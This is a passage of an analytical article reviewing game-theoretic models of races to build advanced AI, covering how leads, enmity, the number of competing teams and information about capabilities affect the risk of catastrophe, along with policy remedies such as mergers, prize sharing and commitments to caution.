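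A larger lead can therefore make a joint pause harder to reach. At *C* = 3, for example, both states may pause when Δ is 0 or 0.1, but at 0.2 the laggard races. That race is still fairly safe because the laggard usually loses. The formulas imply a catastrophe risk of about 6 percent at Δ = 0.2 and 3 percent at Δ = 0.3, compared with 15 percent when both race. This agrees with the basic model's conclusion that a larger lead reduces risk, although a joint pause would reduce it to zero.

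A smaller winner's advantage makes it easier for both states to pause. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, states that are level in the race can sustain a joint pause with *C* at only 0.8 instead of 1.6. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control over AI as costly, which would have the same effect as lowering enmity. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters and new safety institutes, but none of these measures *C*.

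Under the model's "moratorium", both states pause, but one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, more slowly and with no risk. This is closer to a race with full precautions than to an indefinite ban, and a ban that denied both states the prize would be harder to sustain. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

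### Deploying at an expected loss

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion about the losses from disaster in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a draft dated May 2026. Two players each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π, the system is safe and has value *V*, and the first player keeps most or all of this value while the second gets a share *S*. If the system is unsafe, both players lose *D*.

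A player compares being first with being second. With *S* = 0, it prefers to be first when

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > −(1 − π)*D*

Each player faces the same expected loss from a disaster whoever deploys the system, so it prefers deploying first to letting the other deploy when *V* > *I*/π, where *V* is the system's value, *I* is the cost of deployment and π is the probability that the system is safe. Suppose that probability is 0.8, deployment costs 10 and each player would lose 200 in a disaster. The players will compete to deploy once the system is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the system is worth more than 62.5. If it is worth 40, a player expects to lose 18 by deploying first and 40 by letting the other do so.

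Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". Doubling the harm from a disaster to 400 leaves the lower end at 12.5 and raises the upper end to 112.5. A worse disaster therefore deters no one from deploying, but it makes more of the deployments irrational for the players jointly.

This seems to contradict the finding that worse disasters make races safer, but the two models differ on what overtaking requires. In Tan's basic case, the disaster is equally likely whoever deploys first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a runner-up has to accept extra risk equal to the lead in order to overtake. The formula Δ(1 + *C*)/*e* covers both cases. If the lead Δ is zero, the safety level is zero however large *C* is, as in Tan's result. If there is a lead, a worse disaster (a larger *C*) raises the safety level.

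Tan's extension to players with different beliefs supports this reading. A player that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry, which grows stronger the worse the disaster would be. In the example, a player that puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75 will deploy a system of any positive value. If it instead puts its own chance at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.8, it will wait until the system is worth about 43. A runner-up that has to cut corners to win is in this second situation, if it is honest with itself about the risk.

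Tan also assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys. If the players could trust each other to wait, both could do so and get 0 instead of a loss. The cancellation therefore applies to a race in which neither side can count on the other to wait.

Tan considers two remedies. One makes the first player put up a deposit, which it loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to be twice *D* for the players to choose what is best for both together, and Tan admits that a penalty this large is impossible for a global catastrophe. The other remedy shares the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 44 percent of it. With an even split, neither player has a reason to hurry, since being first brings only the cost of deployment.

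### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In the November 2026 paper on three racing AI companies, Gan tries to separate the desire to win from other reasons for speed. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly catastrophe rates over the period, before a company will accept the delay. Gan calls this required reduction a hurdle, and a higher hurdle means a faster race.

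Under a common rule for all three companies, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, which is simply the cost of receiving profits later. For a racing company it is 8.3 percent, made up of three parts:

- **Discounting**, 0.25 points. Profits are worth less if they arrive later.
- **Shared hazard**, 0.5 points. Each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds for the industry, so it demands three times the reduction before it will slow down.
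- **The contest**, 7.5 points. A company that arrives a month earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize.

Gan assumes that racing companies devote half of their computing power to research, then chooses the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The contest appears overwhelmingly important, but its 7.5 points are the part that discounting and shared hazard leave unexplained, not a measurement. The calculation does show that, in this scenario, those two motives are far too weak to produce so fast a race.

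Removing each cause in turn shows how they affect the risk.

| Case | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power used for research | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, each company counts all its own hazard | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing, speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if Gan removes the shared hazard first. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A month's head start improves a company's prospects of the prize by an amount worth 2.5 percent, but because the company weighs this against only a third of the hazard, it counts as 7.5 percent. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference,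 or 44 percent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

The closest counterpart to enmity in this model is the share of the industry's final value that depends on winning, which Gan sets at one half. Making the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates lowers the racing companies' catastrophe risk from 75 to 49 percent. Halving the share that depends on winning would have the same effect, because only the product of that share and the sensitivity enters the hurdle. The companies start level, so these figures reflect how much losing matters, not the effect of a lead.

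Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed or change the prize for winning. Gan calculates that if every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the racing companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, the most the rule allows. The catastrophe risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. If the companies also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4 percent.

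## What happens when more teams compete

In the basic model, extra teams usually make a race more dangerous, but the reason depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the disaster risk for any number of teams, *n*, when all capabilities are public, when no team knows any capability (even its own), and when each team knows only its own.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, and extra teams shrink that lead. On average, the gap between the top two teams is half as large with five teams as with two.

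When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, teams cannot adjust their precautions to the size of a lead. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its precautions adds to the danger only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by the same amount in both cases. A team with more rivals therefore has less to lose by cutting precautions, and the equilibrium safety level is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

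The table compares the two cases at *e* = 1 and μ = 1.

| Teams | Average lead | Disaster risk, public capabilities | Each team's chance of winning | Disaster risk, no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% | 90% |

### When more teams lower the risk

In the third case, where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can sometimes lower the overall risk, an exception missing from the paper's abstract. A team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams take more precautions. Extra rivals lead each team to take fewer precautions here too. At *e* = 0.5, a team with capability 1.2 chooses 0.8 against one rival but only 0.4 against four. But the strongest team always wins, and with more teams the strongest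 is less likely to be weak. If skill matters a great deal (a large μ), this can outweigh the drop in each team's precautions.

| Capability range (μ), at *e* = 0.5 | Risk, 2 teams | Risk, 3 teams | Risk, 5 teams | Risk, 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% | 83% |
| 2 | 19% | 25% | 44% | 67% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 7.4% | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 34% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 17% |

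At μ = 5, a team with one rival takes every precaution unless its capability is below 1.5. Both teams are below 1.5 in 9 percent of races, and a third of those races end in disaster. A team with four rivals takes every precaution only if its capability is at least 3, but all five teams are below 3 in only 7.8 percent of races. The winner's capability in those races is usually not far below 3, so only a sixth of them end in disaster.

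The exception is narrow, because five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to 5 percent. Adding more teams also eventually raises the risk again. The formula implies that at μ = 5 the safest number is four, and that eight teams are more dangerous than two. The exception also requires teams to keep their capabilities secret. With the same μ and *e* but public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent. Armstrong and colleagues see little use in splitting teams up on purpose, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

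### Adding or merging particular teams

The averages above are over randomly drawn teams, whereas a regulator has to deal with particular companies. In the race between teams with capabilities 0.8 and 0.5, with *e* = 0.5 and capabilities public, the leader's safety level is 0.6. Adding a third team with capability 0.2 does not change it.

A new team affects the risk only if it is one of the top two. Suppose its capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half the time it falls below the second team's 0.5 and has no effect. The rest of the time it shrinks the lead. Averaged over all cases, the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 57 percent. A much stronger newcomer would make the race safer. With a capability of 1.3, for example, it would lead by 0.5 and take every precaution.

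Armstrong and colleagues say the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. In their model, the benefit depends on which groups merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and a merged team is as capable as its stronger member. If the top two merge, the third team becomes the leader's closest rival, so the lead rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the leader takes every precaution. If the third team's capability were 0.45 instead, the lead would rise only to 0.35 and the safety level only to 0.7.

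If the second and third teams merge instead, the lead stays at 0.3 and the chance of disaster stays at 40 percent. But if pooling their talent and computing power raises their joint capability to 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent. Mergers are therefore most likely to do harm when trailing developers combine to catch up.

Which teams merge also affects the average risk. For three random teams at *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 75 percent. Merging two of them at random lowers it to 67 percent, the same as for any two-team race. Merging the top two lowers it to 50 percent. The advice to merge projects is therefore best read as advice to merge the leader with its closest rival, though competition authorities have most reason to oppose that merger.

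In the basic model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution. An actual company without rivals might not, as *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows in a model of two firms that can release an AI system immediately or test it first. The paper compares competing firms with firms that maximize joint profit, as a merged company would. In the cases it studies, early release loses money on average. If tests are accurate, a merged company would wait for the results, but competitors may both release early because the first to market gains a larger share.

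If tests are poor and the two systems are likely to have the same faults, competition can instead delay release. One firm's release shows whether both systems are safe, so each competitor may wait for the other to go first, while a merged company would release both systems early. This result depends on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so it has little bearing on disasters that nobody can undo.

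Choi and colleagues also find that a single company's incentives match society's only if it pays for the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefit. A company that collects half the benefit of its system but pays for a tenth of the damage would release it too readily even with no rival, so a merger can end the race without fixing this problem.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

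*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the "doom risk", the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once built. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

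Their main result on competition is that when more firms share the same total resources (fragmentation), AGI arrives sooner and the doom risk rises. The industry moves some of its spending from safety to speed.

They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

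A simplified, illustrative race with the same ingredients reproduces these results, though it doesn't use the paper's equations. Each firm's chance of being first is proportional to its spending on speed, and the risk of doom equals the fraction of its resources that the winner spent on speed. A safe win is worth 200 to the winner and nothing to the others, and doom is worth −100 to every firm. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take five years on average. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

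| Firms sharing the pool | Doom risk | Each firm's expected value when AGI arrives | Doom risk if the pool doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 131 | 19% |
| 2 | 30% | 41 | 28% |
| 4 | 33% | 0 | 33% |
| 8 | 35% | −19 | 36% |

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms can be trapped in a race that they expect to lose from, because dropping out would be worse. Whether this happens depends on the number of firms, and the critical number is four. With eight firms, each expects to lose 19 when AGI arrives, but a firm that dropped out would expect to lose about 35, because the other seven would carry on and it could no longer win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the same trap for two players.

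The last column shows the paper's most surprising result. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the doom risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above. In the simplified race, the effect on risk reverses because firms' preferences about delay change. Below the critical number, AGI is worth having on average, so firms hurry partly to get its benefits sooner. Extra resources bring those benefits closer anyway, so firms have less reason to hurry and can spend more on safety. Above the critical number, each firm expects AGI to hurt it and wants it to come later, which gives it a reason to hold back. When its rivals have plenty of resources, holding back delays AGI only a little, so the firm shifts toward speed.

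When speed only improves a firm's chances, every firm might win, so every firm affects the others' choices. In the basic model with public capabilities, only the runner-up affects the leader's choice. The closest case in the basic model is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, and extra teams also make everyone more reckless. The basic model has no critical number, because its teams' payoffs never fall below zero, the value of a disaster.

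### Which policies help

Limits on computing power delay AGI however many teams compete, but because the resource effect changes sign, they lower the doom risk only above the critical number of competitors. Below that number, they make AGI more dangerous when it comes. Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors, then supporting the remaining ones so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. The limit has to come first because the same support would raise the doom risk in a crowded industry.

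A second policy is to help firms commit to caution. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly promise to spend more on safety and move more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules for the same reason, so a company that lobbies for regulation while investing billions in AI is not necessarily inconsistent.

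Gan finds that when one company shows a little restraint, its rivals' response depends on the number of companies and on the size of the prize relative to what each surviving company is worth without it. With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than 3 times that value. The threshold rises to 8 times with four companies and 15 times with five. If the prize is below the threshold, the rivals speed up. A promise of restraint by one company is therefore less likely to slow the others when more companies compete.

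The third policy is a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed. UChicago Harris reports that it could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. In the basic model with public capabilities, the project would help only if it were far ahead. Suppose it always takes full precautions and joins the race between companies with capabilities 0.8 and 0.5 at *e* = 0.5. It wins only if its capability is at least 1.3, because otherwise the leading company prefers to beat it. At 1.25 it would do slight harm, because the leading company would lower its safety level from 0.6 to 0.55 to stay ahead.

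### Whether each new team adds danger

In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Two racing companies spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and face a catastrophe risk of 53 percent. Three spend 50 percent and face a risk of 75 percent. Four or five spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face a risk of 81 percent.

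These figures rest on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same for any number of companies, so each company's part shrinks as others join. The increase in risk comes entirely from incentives, because each company takes into account less of the hazard it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from.

If each company's hazard instead stays the same size as more companies join, the incentive to race stops growing after the third company. Under Gan's formula, the hurdle for accepting a month's delay is 7.5 percent with two companies, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. The hurdle falls because a month's head start adds less to a company's chance of winning when it has many rivals. With more than three companies, each may therefore slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates because more companies could cause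 a catastrophe.

Polborn (2025), who later co-wrote the paper on fragmentation, reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology both stronger and riskier. A catastrophe occurs if the least restricted technology crosses a danger threshold that nobody knows in advance. Two players are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful, as long as no player values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe.

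In Polborn's numerical example, the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe falls as more players compete. If a 10 percent stronger technology improves a player's odds against a rival by a third, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two players, 4.5 percent with five and 2.6 percent with ten. If the same advantage multiplies the player's odds by about 17, the chances are 42, 32 and 21 percent.

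Polborn's model differs from the basic model because a team's recklessness can do harm even when that team does not win. In the basic model, when nobody knows any team's capability, a team's recklessness does harm only if that team wins, so each team's share of the danger it creates falls as teams join. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk no matter who wins. That added risk stays nearly the same as the number of players grows, while the gain in the player's chance of winning shrinks.

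Polborn's result applies only to the safest equilibrium. For any number of players, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone is completely reckless, because one player's caution achieves nothing if the others show none. The result also assumes that all players face the same danger threshold, so a new player who is no less cautious than the others adds no risk. This assumption suits a hazard inherent in the technology, such as the early fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but is less suited to accidents at separate companies.

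Even in Polborn's model, a newcomer helps only if it is not much more eager to win than the existing players, because the most eager player determines the risk. In the example with a 6.7 percent risk, a third player that values winning 11 percent more than the other two cancels the whole benefit of having three players. A third player that values winning twice as much as the others raises the risk to 11 percent.

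## Why knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues solve the basic model under three conditions: no information (teams do not even know their own capability), private information (each team knows only its own) and public information (each team knows every team's). In all three, teams know how many rivals they have, the range from which the model draws capabilities, and how much everyone minds losing.

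With public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. The other two conditions need a different method, because a team that cannot see its rivals does not know whether it leads or by how much. It can only weigh the average gain from a small cut in safety against the average loss. In equilibrium the two are equal, because every team would cut safety further if the gain were larger and add precautions if the loss were.

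### No information

Without any information, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and are equally likely to win. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of teams. With more rivals there are more teams to pass, but it is also more likely that some other team stays ahead. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *es*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*es*/μ. The cost is that the team's system is now less safe by ε, which matters only if the team would have won anyway. The expected cost is therefore ε/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

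*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if μ is greater than *en*

For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, this safety level is 0.5. A team that cuts its level by 0.01 becomes one percentage point more likely to win a prize worth 0.5, a gain of 0.005. It also loses 0.01 in the half of races it would have won anyway, an average loss of 0.005, which cancels the gain. If both teams started at 0.8, the gain would be 0.008 and the loss still 0.005, so both would cut their safety levels.

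### Private information

A team that knows its own capability, *x*, can choose its safety level based on *x*. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always gets a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to destroy some of its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues later proved this for their own version of the model.

Suppose every team spends the same fraction *k* of its capability on safety, so that *s* = *kx* and its score is (1 − *k*)*x*. The scores are then closer together than the capabilities. A team that cuts its safety level by ε passes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *k*) higher than its own, which is more than ε.

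For two teams, the chance that the rival is in that band is ε/((1 − *k*)μ), and winning is worth *ekx*. The cost is ε multiplied by the team's existing chance of winning, *x*/μ. Setting gain equal to cost gives *ek* = 1 − *k*, so *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). With *n* teams, the gain has an extra factor of *n* − 1 for the additional rivals, and the result is

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if *x* is greater than *en* − *e* + 1

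With two teams and *e* = μ = 1, a team spends half its capability on safety. A team with capability 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and wins 60 percent of the time. Cutting safety by 0.01 lets it pass rivals with capabilities between 0.6 and 0.62, which raises its chance of winning by two percentage points. Since winning is worth 0.3, the team gains 0.006. It also loses 0.006, because winning is now worth 0.01 less in the 60 percent of cases where it would have won anyway.

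### Leads that nobody can see

Neither formula contains the lead. The next table shows the leader's safety level in three races with *e* = 1 and μ = 1. The leader's capability is 0.8 in each race, and only the runner-up's capability changes.

| Runner-up's capability | Lead | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
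| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A large lead makes the leader more careful only when the teams can see it. With private information, the leader's precautions depend on its own capability, not on the size of its lead, because it cannot tell how far ahead it is. A leader with capability 0.4 facing a rival with 0.1 has the same lead of 0.3 as the leader in the second row, but it chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

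The claim that a larger lead increases safety depends on an assumption about what teams know of each other's capabilities. Publishing capabilities lowers the risk when the lead is large and raises it when the lead is small, so its effect on the average risk depends on how often large and small leads occur.

### Comparing the three conditions

| Enmity (*e*) | Capability range (μ) | Disaster risk, no information | Disaster risk, private information | Disaster risk, public information |
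|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

All four rows are for two teams. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and about their own. The first row fits that claim. In the second, publishing capabilities that teams already knew privately changes nothing, and in the last two it makes the race safer. The model therefore doesn't fully support the abstract's claim. The only part that always holds in this model is that knowing no capabilities is at least as safe as knowing only one's own or knowing everyone's.

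Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the exception in the body of the paper, where they write that public information can be safer when μ and *e* are both low. The exception is wider than this suggests. Their formulas imply that for any number of teams, public information is safer than private whenever enmity is below 1 and μ is no larger than *e*. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, it stays safer until μ reaches 1.67, where the risk is 27 percent under both conditions. With *e* = 0.25, it stays safer until μ reaches 2.17 and the risk has fallen to 11 percent. For teams that would rather lose than suffer a disaster, then, public information is the safer of the two in the most dangerous races. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print a condition for the crossing point with a cube where the 2013 formulas lead to a square, which would put it at 2.42 instead of 1.67 for *e* = 0.5.)

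These comparisons use the safest equilibrium of the public race, as Armstrong and colleagues do. In the least safe equilibrium, where the leader's safety level is only Δ, the risk at *e* = μ = 0.5 is 83 percent with public information and 78 percent with private information. The ranking in the abstract is therefore correct if teams expect the worst of one another.

When enmity is low, publishing capabilities can also lower the risk by more than it can raise it. With two teams, making private capabilities public raises the risk by at most 15 percentage points, a maximum reached only when *e* = 1 and μ is about 3.3. At *e* = 0.25 and μ = 1, it lowers the risk by 24 points.

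At the end of the abstract in the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues write that their results point toward safer development if they persist in more realistic models. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, publishing does harm only in races where luck matters little. But publishing can lower the risk even in the basic model, where luck plays no part.

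### Weak winners and close seconds

With private information, the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 4, a team takes less than full precautions if its capability is below 2. Each team is below 2 in half of races, and both are below 2 in a quarter. A third of the races in that quarter end in disaster, so the total risk is 8.3 percent. If μ doubles to 8, both teams are below 2 in only a sixteenth of races, and the risk falls to 2.1 percent.

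With public information, even a strong leader takes risks if it has a close rival, so a race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. In the same example, 44 percent of races have a lead below 1 when μ = 4, and 23 percent do when μ = 8. About half of these races end in disaster, so the total risk of disaster falls only from 23 to 12 percent.

With *n* teams and a large μ, the risk is proportional to 1/μ<sup>*n*</sup> when information is private and to 1/μ when it is public. Publishing capabilities therefore does the most harm when skill matters greatly and there are many teams. With five teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 1.3 percent if capabilities are private and 22 percent if they are public.

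When μ is small, private information loses this advantage because nearly every team's capability is too low for it to take strong precautions. A team facing one rival at *e* = 0.5 needs a capability of 1.5 to take full precautions, and if μ is 0.5, every team falls far short of that. With public information, the leader needs a lead of only 0.5 to take full precautions, and it still takes substantial precautions with a smaller lead.

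The advantage of ignorance is clearest at *e* = μ = 1, where ignorant teams all choose a safety level of 0.5. If they then learn their own capabilities, a team with the maximum capability of 1 still chooses 0.5, and every other team chooses less. Weak teams cut their precautions because they would probably lose anyway, so they have little to lose from winning with a less safe system. Strong teams don't become more careful in return, because they already spend more of their capability on safety than weak teams do. This brings everyone's scores closer together, which makes each small cut more effective at passing a rival. When enmity is below 1 and ignorant teams would not already take full precautions, even the strongest team is less careful than it would be in ignorance.

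Learning everyone's capabilities has a more mixed effect. At *e* = μ = 1, the leader is more careful than an ignorant team if its lead is above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other three quarters, the leader takes fewer precautions than it would have in ignorance, because it learns that a rival is close behind.

### Information hazards

Armstrong and colleagues describe their result as a special case of an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines the term as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

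The standard examples of information hazards are the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The hazard in the race model is different because the information changes how teams expect their rivals to behave, without teaching anyone how to build anything or making any team more capable. A closer parallel is what Bostrom calls a commitment hazard, where learning something makes it harder to commit to a course of action. His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold cannot time a last-moment swerve, so the other driver has reason to give way.

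Ignorance has a similar effect on the race, because teams that do not know where they stand cannot cut their precautions just when a rival is close. But unlike the driver in Bostrom's example, who gains by putting on the blindfold, a team gains by secretly learning where it stands.

In the basic model with two teams and *e* = μ = 1, each team expects a utility of 0.25 if neither knows its own capability. Suppose one team secretly measures its capability while the other stays ignorant and assumes its rival is ignorant too. The team that measures can choose a safety level between 0.25 and 0.75 to suit its capability, which raises its expected utility to 0.27. The overall risk falls slightly, from 50 to 48 percent. But if both teams measure and expect the other to have done so, each team's expected utility drops to 0.17 and the risk rises to 67 percent. Neither team has a reason to stay ignorant,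 even though both would prefer mutual ignorance to this outcome.

Bostrom's paper catalogues the possible harms of information without weighing them against the benefits, so calling something an information hazard is not an argument for secrecy. The most obvious benefit that the race model leaves out is knowledge about safety. Every team in the model already knows its exact chance of causing a disaster, whereas a real team that measures its system may discover a danger it had not suspected.

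### Whether a team can be ignorant of its own capability

The safest condition, in which teams do not know their own capabilities, is also the least realistic. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it may seem unusual. They argue that AI research in 2013 was close to it, because people and organizations had a fairly clear idea of their resources and knowledge but did not know how hard AI would be to build or which approaches would lead to it.

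In the model, a team that doesn't know which approach will work can't be sure of its position in the race, because even a well-funded team may be pursuing the wrong one. Uncertainty about how hard AI is for everyone doesn't have this effect. If AI turns out to be harder than expected, every team's capability falls by the same amount and the order of the teams stays the same, so a team can be very unsure when anyone will finish and still know that it is ahead.

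That uncertainty was plausible in 2013. It is harder to defend for companies that test their models throughout development and can compare the results with those of rivals' released models. A company that gets higher scores from a similar method has at least some evidence that it is ahead. The evidence is imperfect because tests measure what a system can do now, while capability in the formal model is the speed at which a team could finish. If the last steps required a new idea, today's scores might be little help in predicting who would have it first. That would restore some of the uncertainty, though probably not all of it.

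Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the no-information case as a lower bound on what states know, since a state is likely to have some understanding of how to build the technology. They consider private information more realistic because states keep important projects secret. For example, the Soviet biological weapons program operated in closed cities that were missing from most maps and that even Soviet citizens could not enter.

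Today's AI companies fall somewhere between the cases of private and public information. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish the capabilities of deployed systems, which everyone can observe, from those of internal systems, which are often private. A rival can therefore see roughly where a company stood some time ago. The comparison between private and public information matters most for policy, but the basic model gives no single answer about which is better. Ignorance is preferable to both in the model, but companies probably can no longer choose it.

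### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between private and public information with four technology races, pairing each kind of information with a large and a small gap between the competitors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for intercontinental missiles as their example of private information with a large gap. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how fast his factories were producing missiles, and the United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state takes more risks when it thinks it is weak, as in the private-information model, and that the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union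 had demonstrated a real lead.

The paper's example of public information with a small gap is the space race. Before October 1957, each side knew that the other had a satellite program, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress and gave its own program low priority. The launch of Sputnik that month showed that the United States was behind. It then gave new priority to its delayed Vanguard project, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik.

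For public information with a large gap, they point to countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not race against states that were openly far ahead. Their last example, for private information with a small gap, is South Africa's secret nuclear weapons program, which did not start a race with its rivals.

These cases illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it. In the missile race, the United States had wrong beliefs about its rival, whereas teams in the private-information model are uncertain but not mistaken about the range of possible rivals. South Africa also doesn't seem to have been a close second to a capable leader. Most importantly, the danger in the model is an accident caused by skipped precautions. Building more missiles or launching a satellite sooner is evidence of haste, but not necessarily of skipped precautions.

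### Revealing capabilities and sharing methods

A company can reveal what its system does without revealing how it works. Only the first kind of disclosure counts as a change of information in the basic model, because sharing the method also changes capabilities.

Bostrom (2017) examines this other kind of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If every developer has access to the same algorithms or source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race becomes closer. A leader may then be unable to pause without losing its place. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the system is working. A team that stopped to do this might lose the lead to a less careful one. It might also lose the lead if the mechanism made its system run much more slowly.

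In the basic model, sharing methods is like lowering μ, and it can raise the risk much more than revealing capabilities does. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, making private capabilities public raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent. If capabilities stay private but the teams share enough knowledge to halve μ, the risk rises from 33 to 67 percent.

The two kinds of openness cannot always be separated. Bostrom notes in his earlier paper that merely showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can help others replicate it. A company that published an impressive test result might therefore show its rivals which line of research to follow. An inspector who confirmed the company's capabilities to rivals only in general terms would give away less.

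### Secrecy and agreements

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that outsiders could encourage teams to share information about their capabilities when μ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They doubt that anyone could influence this much. The advice is also hard to follow because nobody has measured μ or enmity for any actual race, and choosing wrongly between sharing and secrecy would raise the risk.

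They note in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements between teams harder to reach. This may matter more than the information hazard. With two teams, enmity *e* = 1 and μ = 2, publishing capabilities adds 8 points to the risk. If openness also builds enough trust to lower enmity to 0.76, it cancels this increase, and any further fall in enmity makes publishing safer than secrecy. A binding agreement on full precautions would eliminate the risk, but teams can hardly enforce one without some knowledge of what the others are doing.

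Knowing the capabilities can also make companies more willing to sign windfall clauses, which commit the winner to giving away part of the prize. Bova and colleagues compare clauses signed before anyone knows who is ahead with clauses signed afterward. They find that companies often accept a wider range of clauses once capabilities are public.

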